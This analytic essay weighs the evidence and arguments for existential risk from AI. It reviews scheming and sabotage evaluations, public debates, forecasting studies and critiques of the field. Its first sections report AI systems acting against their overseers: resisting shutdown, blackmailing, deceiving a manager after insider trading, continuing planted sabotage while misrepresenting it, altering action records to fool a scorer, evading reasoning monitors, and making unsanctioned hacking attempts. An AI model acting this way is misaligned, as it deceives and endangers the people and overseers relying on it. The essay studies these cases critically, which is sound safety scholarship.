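*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It distinguishes between a system's ability to do something and its inclination to do it. If a model lies when a researcher tells it to, that shows it can lie, but only lying without being asked would show that it is inclined to.

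Several experiments tested whether models were inclined to misbehave. In one, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had told them not to. In another, a model managing a share portfolio received an insider tip while under pressure to improve its results. It sometimes traded on the tip and then misled its manager about the reason. In a third, a model read in a fictional company's emails that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed him.

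These cases refute the claim that language models never resist shutdown or deceive people without being told to. As counterexamples, they work like thought experiments that somebody has carried out, and they are equally poor evidence of how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), AISI tried to measure how often four Anthropic models would undermine research meant to make AI safer. The models were Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete whole tasks without human help. AISI wrote 297 scenarios, which differed in the research's purpose and method and in whether it threatened the model's own continued operation. Other AI models checked the results for sabotage, and people reviewed what they flagged.

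None of the four models sabotaged the research spontaneously. In an earlier round with four models, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*) also found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do the work. These are the best results so far for people who doubt that present systems will turn against their developers to protect themselves, but they don't rule out rare failures. A model that sabotages one task in a thousand would have a 74 percent chance (0.999<sup>297</sup>) of getting through all 297 scenarios without sabotaging anything, assuming that AISI ran each scenario once and the results were independent.

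In a second experiment, AISI gave each model a history in which it appeared to have already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, its visible work differed from its reasoning in 65 percent of cases, typically by presenting the sabotage as harmless. The figure was 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

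The second experiment is weaker evidence of what models are inclined to do, because AISI supplied the bad beginning. But a model in real use might also take over a task that another model has begun badly. The results support the premise that some systems will deceive people, though the deception occurred in a small share of cases and under artificial conditions. They don't show that any model had a lasting goal of its own, which a plan to take power would require.

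Bostrom's treacherous turn poses a more fundamental problem for such tests. When asked, all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use, so they might have behaved well because they recognised a test. AISI has also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, which its methods might not catch. These possibilities make good behaviour in the tests less reassuring, but they aren't evidence that the models were hiding anything.

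The Hugging Face records give some evidence against a treacherous turn by present systems. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent did so in small trials. When the agents gave a motive in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer. They rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and they discussed their cheating openly in reasoning that OpenAI's staff could later read. In Bostrom's story, the AI becomes good at hiding its goals before anyone catches it hiding them badly, but people have already caught AI systems hiding things badly many times.

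OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning when researchers told them to. This shows that the models are able to evade monitoring, but not that they are inclined to. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings could be true, since a model can improve on average and get worse in one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

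### What a polite refusal shows

The prediction that AI systems will do harm by taking instructions too literally has done worst. Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best model available, and it listed sensible strategies for finding a cure for cancer. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it replied that it would not, because it would aim to save lives and "not to create unnecessary harm". He also asked about the game in which an earlier agent had collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. GPT-4o answered that this would be counterproductive, since only opened chests earned points.

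Thorstad draws on work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models understand ordinary morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. This weakens one reason to think alignment will be difficult. If a system already knows most of what people take for granted, its users don't have to list every harm it should avoid.

The Hugging Face agents were told to use one weakness and nothing else. They understood this restriction well enough to discuss it at length, and then put great effort into getting around it. A literal-minded agent would have tried the impossible task, failed and stopped, so being too literal doesn't explain their failure either.

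A verbal refusal and good conduct in a long task are different kinds of evidence. Thorstad named the terrible act and asked for a single answer. Any model that knows what people consider wrong can answer correctly, whether or not this knowledge would guide its actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 percent of models that would behave well in a long task would refuse when asked, and so would 95 percent of models that would behave badly. Someone who was 50 percent confident that a model would behave well should be only about 51 percent confident after hearing it refuse.

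In a long task, nobody points out the terrible act to the model. The model may reach it through many small steps that each seem to help, after every permitted method has failed, and other agents may already be doing it. The Hugging Face agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical, but most went ahead. Bostrom's defenders had said that a system could understand morality without being motivated to act on it, and these agents behaved that way.

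The comparison is limited, though, because GPT-4o took no part in the attack, and the agents that did might have given worse answers. To test the gap properly, researchers would have to question a model and then watch the same model at work. AISI's cheating study came close to this by asking models about their conduct afterwards. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models described that conduct as wrong less than half the time. So models that give good answers about imaginary tumours may still give poor ones about their own behaviour.

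The two acts also differ greatly in how bad they are. A system willing to break into a company's computers might still refuse to kill anyone, just as some agents that used stolen passwords refused to go further. Good moral understanding may make the worst outcomes less likely even if it doesn't prevent less serious ones. No test so far shows how much protection moral understanding would give if a system had a real chance of taking control.

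### Contrived tests and role-play

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs repeating a demand for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

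Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming research. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and describe models in words that assume human thoughts and motives. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs because "Nothing else matters", and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. If the model disabled an oversight mechanism, it may only have been following that instruction. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI could pose an existential risk, and they want stronger evidence because they take that risk seriously.

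Researchers who worked on the blackmail experiment at Anthropic have defended it. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, one of them, Lynch, explains that they closed off the model's other options until the harmful act was the best way to reach its goal. But he says that they never told the model to commit blackmail and that it could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger points out that they clearly presented the experiment as a stress test, not as normal use.

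This is a fair defence of the experiment as a counterexample. To use the experiment as a forecast, we would need to know how often real situations leave a model with no harmless way to reach its goal, and the experiment can't measure that.

A related objection is that the models are only playing a part. They learned from human writing, which is full of blackmail and betrayal, so a story about a secret affair and a threatened replacement may prompt them to continue it as a thriller. But Summerfield and colleagues mention the same training data as a reason scheming is possible, since models might copy human schemes in actions as well as words. A model that plays a villain while it has access to real computers can do as much harm as one that isn't playing a part.

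The Hugging Face attack answers part of the sceptics' case, because nobody designed the test to provoke misconduct and the victim was real. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems, so it apparently knew that the attack was outside the exercise. But sceptics can reply that OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, had switched off some of its safety filters for the test, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Ordinary users also assign impossible tasks, but rarely to tens of thousands of agents at once.

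Some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe could also affect our understanding of the attack. AI analysts chose many of the quotations from the agents, and what a model writes while reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acts as it does. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers gave models hints that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned using the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. We can therefore be more confident that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face than about why they did it.

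Whether the models were playing a part matters most for an incident in AISI's own tests in late July 2026. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against dangerous hacking, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. According to the technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, 122 attempts at two hacking challenges included 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account and approached the maintainer of a real software project as part of a planned supply-chain attack. The attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

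AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it took them for characters in an exercise, the incident is poor evidence that it would knowingly harm anyone, though still good evidence that a system could do great damage without meaning to because it mistakes the world for a game. But such a system could disempower humanity only if it kept making that mistake throughout a long and difficult plan while understanding the world well enough for the plan to succeed.

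## The arguments in live public debates

A reader of Carlsmith's report can stop at any premise to look for evidence and return to it later, but people at a public debate hear each argument once, at the speaker's pace, and then vote. On 22 June 2023, a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto heard four scientists debate the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark as the speakers for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

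None of the four speakers was a philosopher, but many of their arguments came from the philosophers' case for AI risk. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by rebuttals, about forty minutes of discussion, and closing statements. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, so a speaker presenting it in an opening statement would have had one minute for each.

### What the speakers argued

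Before the debate, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed the speakers (The Hub, 2023). Tegmark described three ways that AI could wipe people out. A system might kill us by relentlessly pursuing a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient system to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that leave their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until people have given up control without any machine seizing it. Carlsmith's six premises cover only the first.

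Bengio said a system might turn against people because staying in existence helps with almost any goal, and a system that wants to survive may need to control its environment, including us. This is a short version of the instrumental convergence argument, and it omits the premises about the agent's other goals that Thorstad thinks the argument needs. Listeners have little chance to go back and look for the missing premises, as readers can.

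LeCun considered safety an engineering problem. He said that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He thought that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, and that machines needn't have this desire, just as orangutans don't. This doesn't answer Bengio, whose argument relies on the usefulness of control, not a desire for dominance. LeCun also made the more relevant point that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines, and said that engineers gave up on nuclear-powered cars because they were too dangerous. His opponents could reply that an AI system might look safe until after deployment.

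Mitchell said that present systems have no desires or agency, and that society's complexity protects it against sudden shocks. She also corrected a popular story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and lied to him. A person had typed in every step and suggested hiring a worker, and the model couldn't access the web. Her correction was a good reason to distrust that story, but it wouldn't apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face three years later, since no human was guiding their steps.

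The two opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed with each other about a great deal. Karl von Wendt, who supported the motion, summarized their positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). By his account, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future but would stay docile, while Mitchell thought it wasn't coming in the foreseeable future. In Carlsmith's terms, Mitchell rejected the premise about timelines, and LeCun rejected the one about the difficulty of alignment. An argument built as a chain of premises fails if any one of them is false, so its opponents don't have to agree on which to reject. Von Wendt suspected that the disagreement helped the opponents, because LeCun seemed moderate next to Mitchell, but he called this guess highly speculative.

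### Possible, likely or soon

The motion didn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before AI "poses an existential threat". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener sees a 40 percent chance that Mitchell is right that superintelligence is far away and, if Mitchell is wrong, a 40 percent chance that LeCun is right that people will control it. That leaves a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both are wrong. The listener might vote against the motion because she thinks one of them is probably right, or for it because she finds a 36 percent risk terrifying.

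The speakers used different standards too. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic video summary that garbles several names, gives a rough account of what they said. Near the end, one speaker, apparently Tegmark, told the audience that any probability above zero was enough to vote for the motion. LeCun had already said that he couldn't disprove the frightening scenarios but considered the risk negligible. If any probability above zero was enough, LeCun's concession would have won the debate for the other side.

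A standard that low is hard to accept because it counts every epistemic possibility as a threat. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, gave a counterexample in the LessWrong discussion of his post on the debate. If everyone jumped off a cliff at once, humanity would go extinct, but nobody calls this an existential risk, because it won't happen. Byrnes thought LeCun saw extinction by AI in roughly the same way.

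A yes-or-no vote can't record how far apart the estimates of the risk were. In von Wendt's account, Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. The first figure is more than ten million times the second.

Even an attentive listener could mistake the probability of one premise for that of the conclusion. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio as giving a 10 to 50 percent probability of existential risk. Bengio wrote to correct him, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If we multiply it by Carlsmith's estimates for his last five premises, whose product is about 8 percent, the probability of catastrophe is between 0.8 and 4 percent.

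In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Byrnes describes a similar confusion between "existential" and "soon". If astronomers found a giant meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat. The motion mentioned neither language models nor a date, but the speakers spent much of their time on whether language models would lead to human-level AI, and how quickly. Byrnes also blames his own side, since he thought Bengio came close to conceding that AI would be worth worrying about only if it arrived within twenty years. But in the interview, Bengio had said he would worry even if it took thirty, because people might need decades to prepare.

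### Who had to prove what

Tegmark and Mitchell each put the burden of proof on the other side. Tegmark demanded extraordinary evidence that AI isn't a threat. Mitchell thought that those who predict a catastrophe should provide the evidence, and compared calls to restrict AI with calls to halt vaccination because of unfounded fears.

Part of the trouble was that they were discussing two burdens of proof at once. Tegmark pointed out that drug companies must persuade regulators that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. That rule governs what people may do while they are uncertain. It doesn't imply that an untested drug is probably harmful, and a similar rule for AI wouldn't be evidence that AI is dangerous. Likewise, the vaccine comparison may show that we shouldn't ban a useful technology without evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is unlikely.

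Byrnes complains that all four speakers and the moderator kept changing the subject to policy. Someone can think that alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting Prohibition, and Byrnes believed AI was very dangerous but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. He raises a related objection to Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation and bias. Extinction deserves attention if its probability is 10 percent, even if other causes get less, but not if its probability is practically zero. Mitchell's claim therefore assumes that the motion is false and can't be used to show that it is.

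He also thinks Mitchell was wrong to ask for evidence in the form of a mathematical model already tested against data. Suppose astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens would do, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a risk without a model must be tiny. It is less useful for estimating the risk from AI, because in the example everyone can already see the fleet. One reader of the post noted that people would believe in a meteor because several space agencies could publish their calculations independently, and that no independent groups of similar standing exist for predictions about AI.

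Another confusion was whether to count the work people will do to prevent a disaster. LeCun thought there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that engineers would do that work. Byrnes compares this to fires in a city. A resident can say that fires hardly ever spread, but that is because the fire chief constantly worries about them. A reader answered that LeCun was more like a fire chief who finds the job easy. That seems closer to the truth, and it would make the dispute mostly technical. Byrnes agrees that the main question between him and LeCun is whether LeCun's design for obedient human-level AI would work, and he has argued elsewhere that it wouldn't.

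With Mitchell, Byrnes would have started by asking how she could be 99 percent sure that human-level AI is more than thirty years away, when thirty years earlier the method behind today's systems had been an obscure part of the field. He would also have pointed out, as defenders of the orthogonality thesis do, that a machine can know what people consider wrong without caring about it. That answers Mitchell's claim on stage that it is a fallacy to imagine a machine that surpasses people in every way but lacks the common sense to understand their requests. According to von Wendt, nobody in the debate mentioned the orthogonality thesis by name.

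### A swing of three points

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. When asked, 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers emailed a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket.

The opponents won by a swing of 3 points, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives 4 points, probably because of rounding. If support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 percent, for example, those figures would round to 67 and 64, but the difference of 3.8 would round to 4. A reader of von Wendt's post copied an early version of the results, which put support at 64 percent after the debate but described the change as a 4-point gain. Von Wendt had also seen a figure of 61 percent at the end of the video, before the organisers published the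 email results. The official figure of 3 points is the best one to use, and it matches the published percentages.

A swing this small is very weak evidence that the debate changed anyone's mind. If nobody changed their mind, but 60 percent of the motion's supporters and 69 percent of its opponents returned the email ballot, support would still appear to fall from 67 to 64 percent. People who had just heard their side do well, or who were annoyed by the other side, might easily have been more likely to vote.

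The swing also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates announced that only 3 percent of the audience had done so, but the totals can't establish this. The swing would also be 3 points if 20 percent moved to the opponents and 17 percent moved the other way. The organisers would have had to match each person's two votes to tell these cases apart.

Even a real 3-point swing wouldn't show which argument caused it. Some people may have accepted LeCun's point about engineering, and others may have decided that a "threat" has to be likely. The opponents won under the contest's rules, which reward changes in opinion, but nearly two-thirds of those who voted afterwards still supported the motion.

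### Vivid cases and missing steps

The speakers relied heavily on comparisons. Video Highlight mentions turbojets, mammoths, a teapot in space, and the question of whether Hitler would have been less dangerous if he had been more intelligent. The Hitler question is a counterexample to the idea that intelligence makes an agent good, and it takes a few seconds to understand, whereas Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis takes several pages.

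Tegmark said that technology's "blast radius" grows as it becomes more powerful, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary* reports that two critics, Tim Scarfe and David Foster, objected that he gave no credible account of how AI would cause extinction. A supporter of the motion made nearly the same complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Byrnes's post, and wanted clear scenarios that show step by step how the disaster would happen. So people on both sides noticed that Tegmark had used an image in place of an argument.

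But a detailed scenario wouldn't fill the gap, because each added step makes it less probable. A chain of premises shows where the uncertainty lies, but it is hard to follow when spoken. Even von Wendt, who could consult the video, mistook the probability of one step for that of another.

Von Wendt thought the format favoured Mitchell's rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology, because everyone in the audience already knew them. Byrnes thought both sides also chose words that made their opponents seem foolish or reckless, which he considered effective for winning a debate but bad for finding the truth. Both explanations are plausible, but both men supported the side that lost, and one debate isn't enough to test either explanation. Both sides used vivid comparisons, so the vote doesn't show whether such comparisons are more persuasive than premises. To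 find out, researchers would have to present the same case in both forms to randomly chosen audiences and compare the results.

### Other formats

The wording of a motion can prevent some of these confusions or cause new ones. In an earlier podcast debate, Stuart Russell and Mitchell debated the motion that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, much of the discussion was about the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell argued that a machine that misunderstood incomplete instructions shouldn't be called truly intelligent. Even if she is right about the word, such a machine could still be dangerous.

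Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) was openly about policy. Tegmark argued for banning superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it, and Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argued against a ban. Debating policy directly avoids one of the problems Byrnes describes, since nobody has to disguise an argument about laws as an argument about facts. The proposed ban also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to wait until scientists were satisfied. But a vote on the ban would be weak evidence of how dangerous people think AI is, since someone who considers the danger serious could still oppose the ban because she thinks some countries would ignore it.

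In June 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, tried debating the premises separately. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (Shapira, 2026), he defended three claims: that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that the outcome will be lethal even if they do. Attendees at a conference in Berkeley challenged him on each claim, one person at a time, and the audience voted on when the next challenger should take over.

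Listeners can follow this more easily than a chain of six premises, but they may misjudge how much a challenger has achieved. Shapira's second and third claims describe two routes to disaster, so he doesn't need both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving soon, that people have a 50 percent chance of failing to align it, which would be fatal, and that an aligned system would still lead to disaster half the time. The total risk is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 60 percent. A challenger who completely refuted the second claim would reduce the risk only to 40 percent. The votes don't show whether anyone noticed this, because the audience voted only on when to change speakers.

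Researchers collected better data at Harvard in March 2026, when Nate Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. A two-sided conversation and questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that, unlike the Munk vote, asked for probabilities and matched each person's answers from before and after the event. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70 percent.

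That figure is high partly because the question was about extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Someone who answered 70 percent but saw only a 30 percent chance of unimpeded development, and no danger otherwise, would put the overall risk at 21 percent. Anyone who quotes the 70 percent without this condition presents a conditional estimate as an overall one. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, so its answers don't represent the public.

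### Looking for what would change minds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people, divided into a group of specialists who were worried about AI and a group of sceptics who were mostly superforecasters. They read and discussed each other's arguments, estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change those estimates. The institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

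The worried group's median estimate fell from about 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' stayed at around 0.1 percent. The two groups remained far apart even though they had far more time than a debate allows and no audience to impress. The live debate format therefore can't be the only reason the Munk speakers persuaded few people.

The collaboration did clarify what the participants disagreed about. One of the most useful questions was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between them. They had fairly similar near-term expectations but disagreed much more about later decades and how quickly the world can change.

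The two groups came closer together when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted severe harms short of extinction, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was then 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. The Munk Debate motion had no date, and the speakers never agreed on what counts as a threat, so some of these sceptics might have voted on opposite sides while agreeing about what will happen. The study was small and its participants weren't a random sample, so its figures are weak evidence of what other people believe.

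## Armchair speculation or ordinary philosophical rigour

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study both argued with explicit reasons and probabilities, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of about two hundred. Some critics think this way of arguing is itself flawed. They complain that abstract concepts have replaced knowledge of real systems, that formal structure makes guesses look authoritative, that the definitions contain unstated and contested values, and that the discussion draws attention away from the harm AI does today. A person can accept one of these complaints and reject the rest, and some of the critics work on AI risk themselves.

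### Abstract concepts and real systems

Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, criticised the arguments from inside the field. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk to effective altruists in London, he said that most arguments for an AI catastrophe relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts", such as optimisation power and general intelligence, and on toy examples like the paperclip maximiser. He thought the arguments had some force but couldn't tell how much. The published case consisted mostly of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it dated from before deep learning transformed AI research.

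Garfinkel also named places where the standard story didn't match the technology. Machine-learning researchers gave a system feedback on its behaviour while it gradually became more capable, whereas in the story a system first becomes enormously capable and then somebody gives it a goal. Machines had also learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can state precisely how to do either. This counted against the standard assumption that a machine would struggle to learn human preferences because nobody can state them precisely.

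Garfinkel's point about preferences has held up well, since GPT-4o could explain what was wrong with giving people tumours. His point about the order of events has held up badly, because developers now give language models broad abilities by training them on vast amounts of text, then shape their behaviour, and users assign the goals last. Nobody could have settled either question without looking at how engineers build AI, which supports Garfinkel's complaint. But he could make the comparison only because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had stated their assumptions clearly enough.

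Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, is much harsher. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously plausible without explaining how it would emerge. He also sees no reason to think that software built to pursue a fixed goal could adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't need that claim, because it treats domination only as a means to whatever goal the system already has. Thorstad and Gallow challenge the argument more effectively by attacking the step from "power is useful" to "AI will seek power".

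Grba also reports that Massimo Pigliucci accuses Bostrom of reviving "analytic metaphysics", the attempt to learn about the material world just by thinking about it. There are endless hypothetical worlds, and Pigliucci thinks only science can tell us which of the logically possible ones are physically possible. This is a good objection to treating the orthogonality thesis as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it as Bostrom did, to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

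Defenders can add that a new danger has no track record. A critic in 2003 who wanted data on highly capable AI agents would have had to wait about twenty years. When researchers had systems to test, they looked for resistance to shutdown and for good behaviour that stops when nobody is watching, partly because philosophers had described both. The armchair work was useful as a source of hypotheses. That defence gets weaker as evidence accumulates, and it does not justify continuing to rely on thought experiments about paperclip-making AIs when there are real agents to study.

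Garfinkel also worried about what he called justification drift. If a community stays equally interested in AI while its reasons keep changing, its members may be defending a conclusion they are unwilling to give up. The reasons have shifted from early stories about machines that took instructions too literally to later arguments about training that produces the wrong goals. Some effective altruists answer that the later arguments keep what was right in the earlier ones and add new premises and evidence.

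Both descriptions could fit the same history. One way to tell which is right is to check whether people became less confident, at least for a while, when an old reason failed. Garfinkel later argued that a community that took years to notice problems with its classic arguments should also doubt its ability to judge the new ones.

He didn't conclude that people should abandon the subject. No other way of improving the distant future looked certain to work either, and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind.

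### Formal structure and false authority

Grba thinks that a "veneer of scientific rigor" gives the technology industry a respectability it hasn't earned. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had worked on existential risk, made a related criticism in a 2021 paper on how to study the subject. As Grba summarises it, expected-value calculations need probabilities, and existential risks are among the cases where people know least about them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for similar reasons that governments should base policy on such numbers.

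Grba also cites work by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, which he takes to show that even the best forecasters do no better than chance three to five years ahead. If so, the superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent for 2070 is as unreliable as Soares's 77 percent. A critic who claims that nobody can predict the future of AI therefore undermines the claim that a takeover is too unlikely to plan for. Grba comes close to making both claims when he calls speculation about AI "utterly frivolous".

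False authority is a real danger, though, especially when other writers reuse a number. Ord's 10 percent began as one philosopher's judgement. Shulman and Thornley then used it in a cost-benefit analysis, and a reader who sees only the resulting dollar figures could easily think they were measured. The remedy is to report the range of expert disagreement alongside the number. Leaving out numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because famous signatures on an open letter can also lend authority to a guess.

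Explicit premises also make it easier to find mistakes. Garfinkel showed this by examining a simple argument for working on AI. The argument is that the future matters most, technology will greatly change it, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies, so people who want to influence the future should work on AI. He accepted much of this but denied that the conclusion follows. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the importance of the industrial revolution could have done very little to make it go better for people today. The argument also needs the premise that people can now push the development of AI in a direction that is foreseeably good and will last.

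Similarly, Svarc could single out one claim in *AI Survival Stories*, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne focused their reply on three of their challenges to the alignment story.

This benefit depends on critics who are willing to read the premises, and in 2018 there were few. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a sympathetic response to the talk, even claims that the field had no good critics, because sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments too obviously wrong to spend time on. An argument that experts have ignored can look as if it has survived their scrutiny. The situation has since improved, and much of the best criticism, including Thorstad's and Gallow's, comes from analytic philosophers.

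### Values inside the definitions

Grba writes that Cremer and Kemp found that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all times and places) and transhumanism (support for using technology to alter human bodies and minds).

Grba finds these values in Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which he reads as covering any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A fair and sustainable civilisation that lasted for millions of years without much new technology would then belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Oddly, a permanent ban on advanced AI would also count as an existential catastrophe if humanity can't reach technological maturity without advanced AI. Someone who accepted the definition without noticing this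 would have ruled out a policy before considering the evidence for it.

The critics are right about this, but the problem can be fixed. Swoboda and colleagues would use "existential" only for extinction, which almost everyone thinks is bad. Carlsmith kept the wider meaning but made the value judgement a separate premise, Catastrophe, to which he assigned 95 percent and the superforecasters assigned 40 percent. A reader who thinks a world run by AI systems would probably be fine could assign that premise 10 percent, which would lower Carlsmith's total from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

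Grba also complains that Russell writes about aligning AI with human interests as if all humans had the same ones. Tegmark admits that people's interests differ, but Grba thinks he avoids discussing present inequalities of power. These complaints have less force against the warning than against the proposed remedy. People whose interests conflict can still agree that they don't want a machine to kill them. But a system that safely obeyed its owners could still be a disaster for everyone whose interests conflicted with theirs, so a political problem would remain even if the technical problem were solved.

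Cremer and Kemp also drew attention to who does the research. In Grba's summary, most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries who work at rich universities and foundations. People with similar lives may find the same premises obvious, which doesn't make those premises false. But writing a premise down exposes it to criticism only if some reader is inclined to doubt it.

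Grba also brings up a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. These facts can reasonably affect how far we trust Bostrom's or the movement's judgement, but they have no bearing on whether power-seeking helps an AI system reach its goals, which we can examine without trusting anyone.

Grba recommends replacing the analytic approach with existentialism, which he describes as a response to the wars, genocides and inequalities of the early twentieth century. He thinks its attention to lived experience gives a better understanding of existential threats than probabilities do. Existentialism might well help people decide how to live with such a threat, or what would be worth saving, but it wouldn't help an official decide whether a danger is likely enough to justify a law.

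Grba's most worrying example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered how to protect civilisation if some future invention made mass destruction easy. One option was to make everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could prevent attacks. Grba reads this as a proposal that could encourage authoritarian governments. Even if Bostrom meant only that a sufficiently dangerous world would need such a system, a government that wanted one anyway could cite his conclusion and ignore the condition attached to it, which is the mistake Nordmann warned about.

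### Present harms

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru considers talk of an existential threat from AI a diversion, promoted by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk increased investment, and they also doubt its other supposed effects. Technology executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives also had a lot of influence on policy in their industries, and they usually played down the danger. An executive who warned of extinction to avoid regulation would be taking a risk, because frightened voters may demand more regulation.

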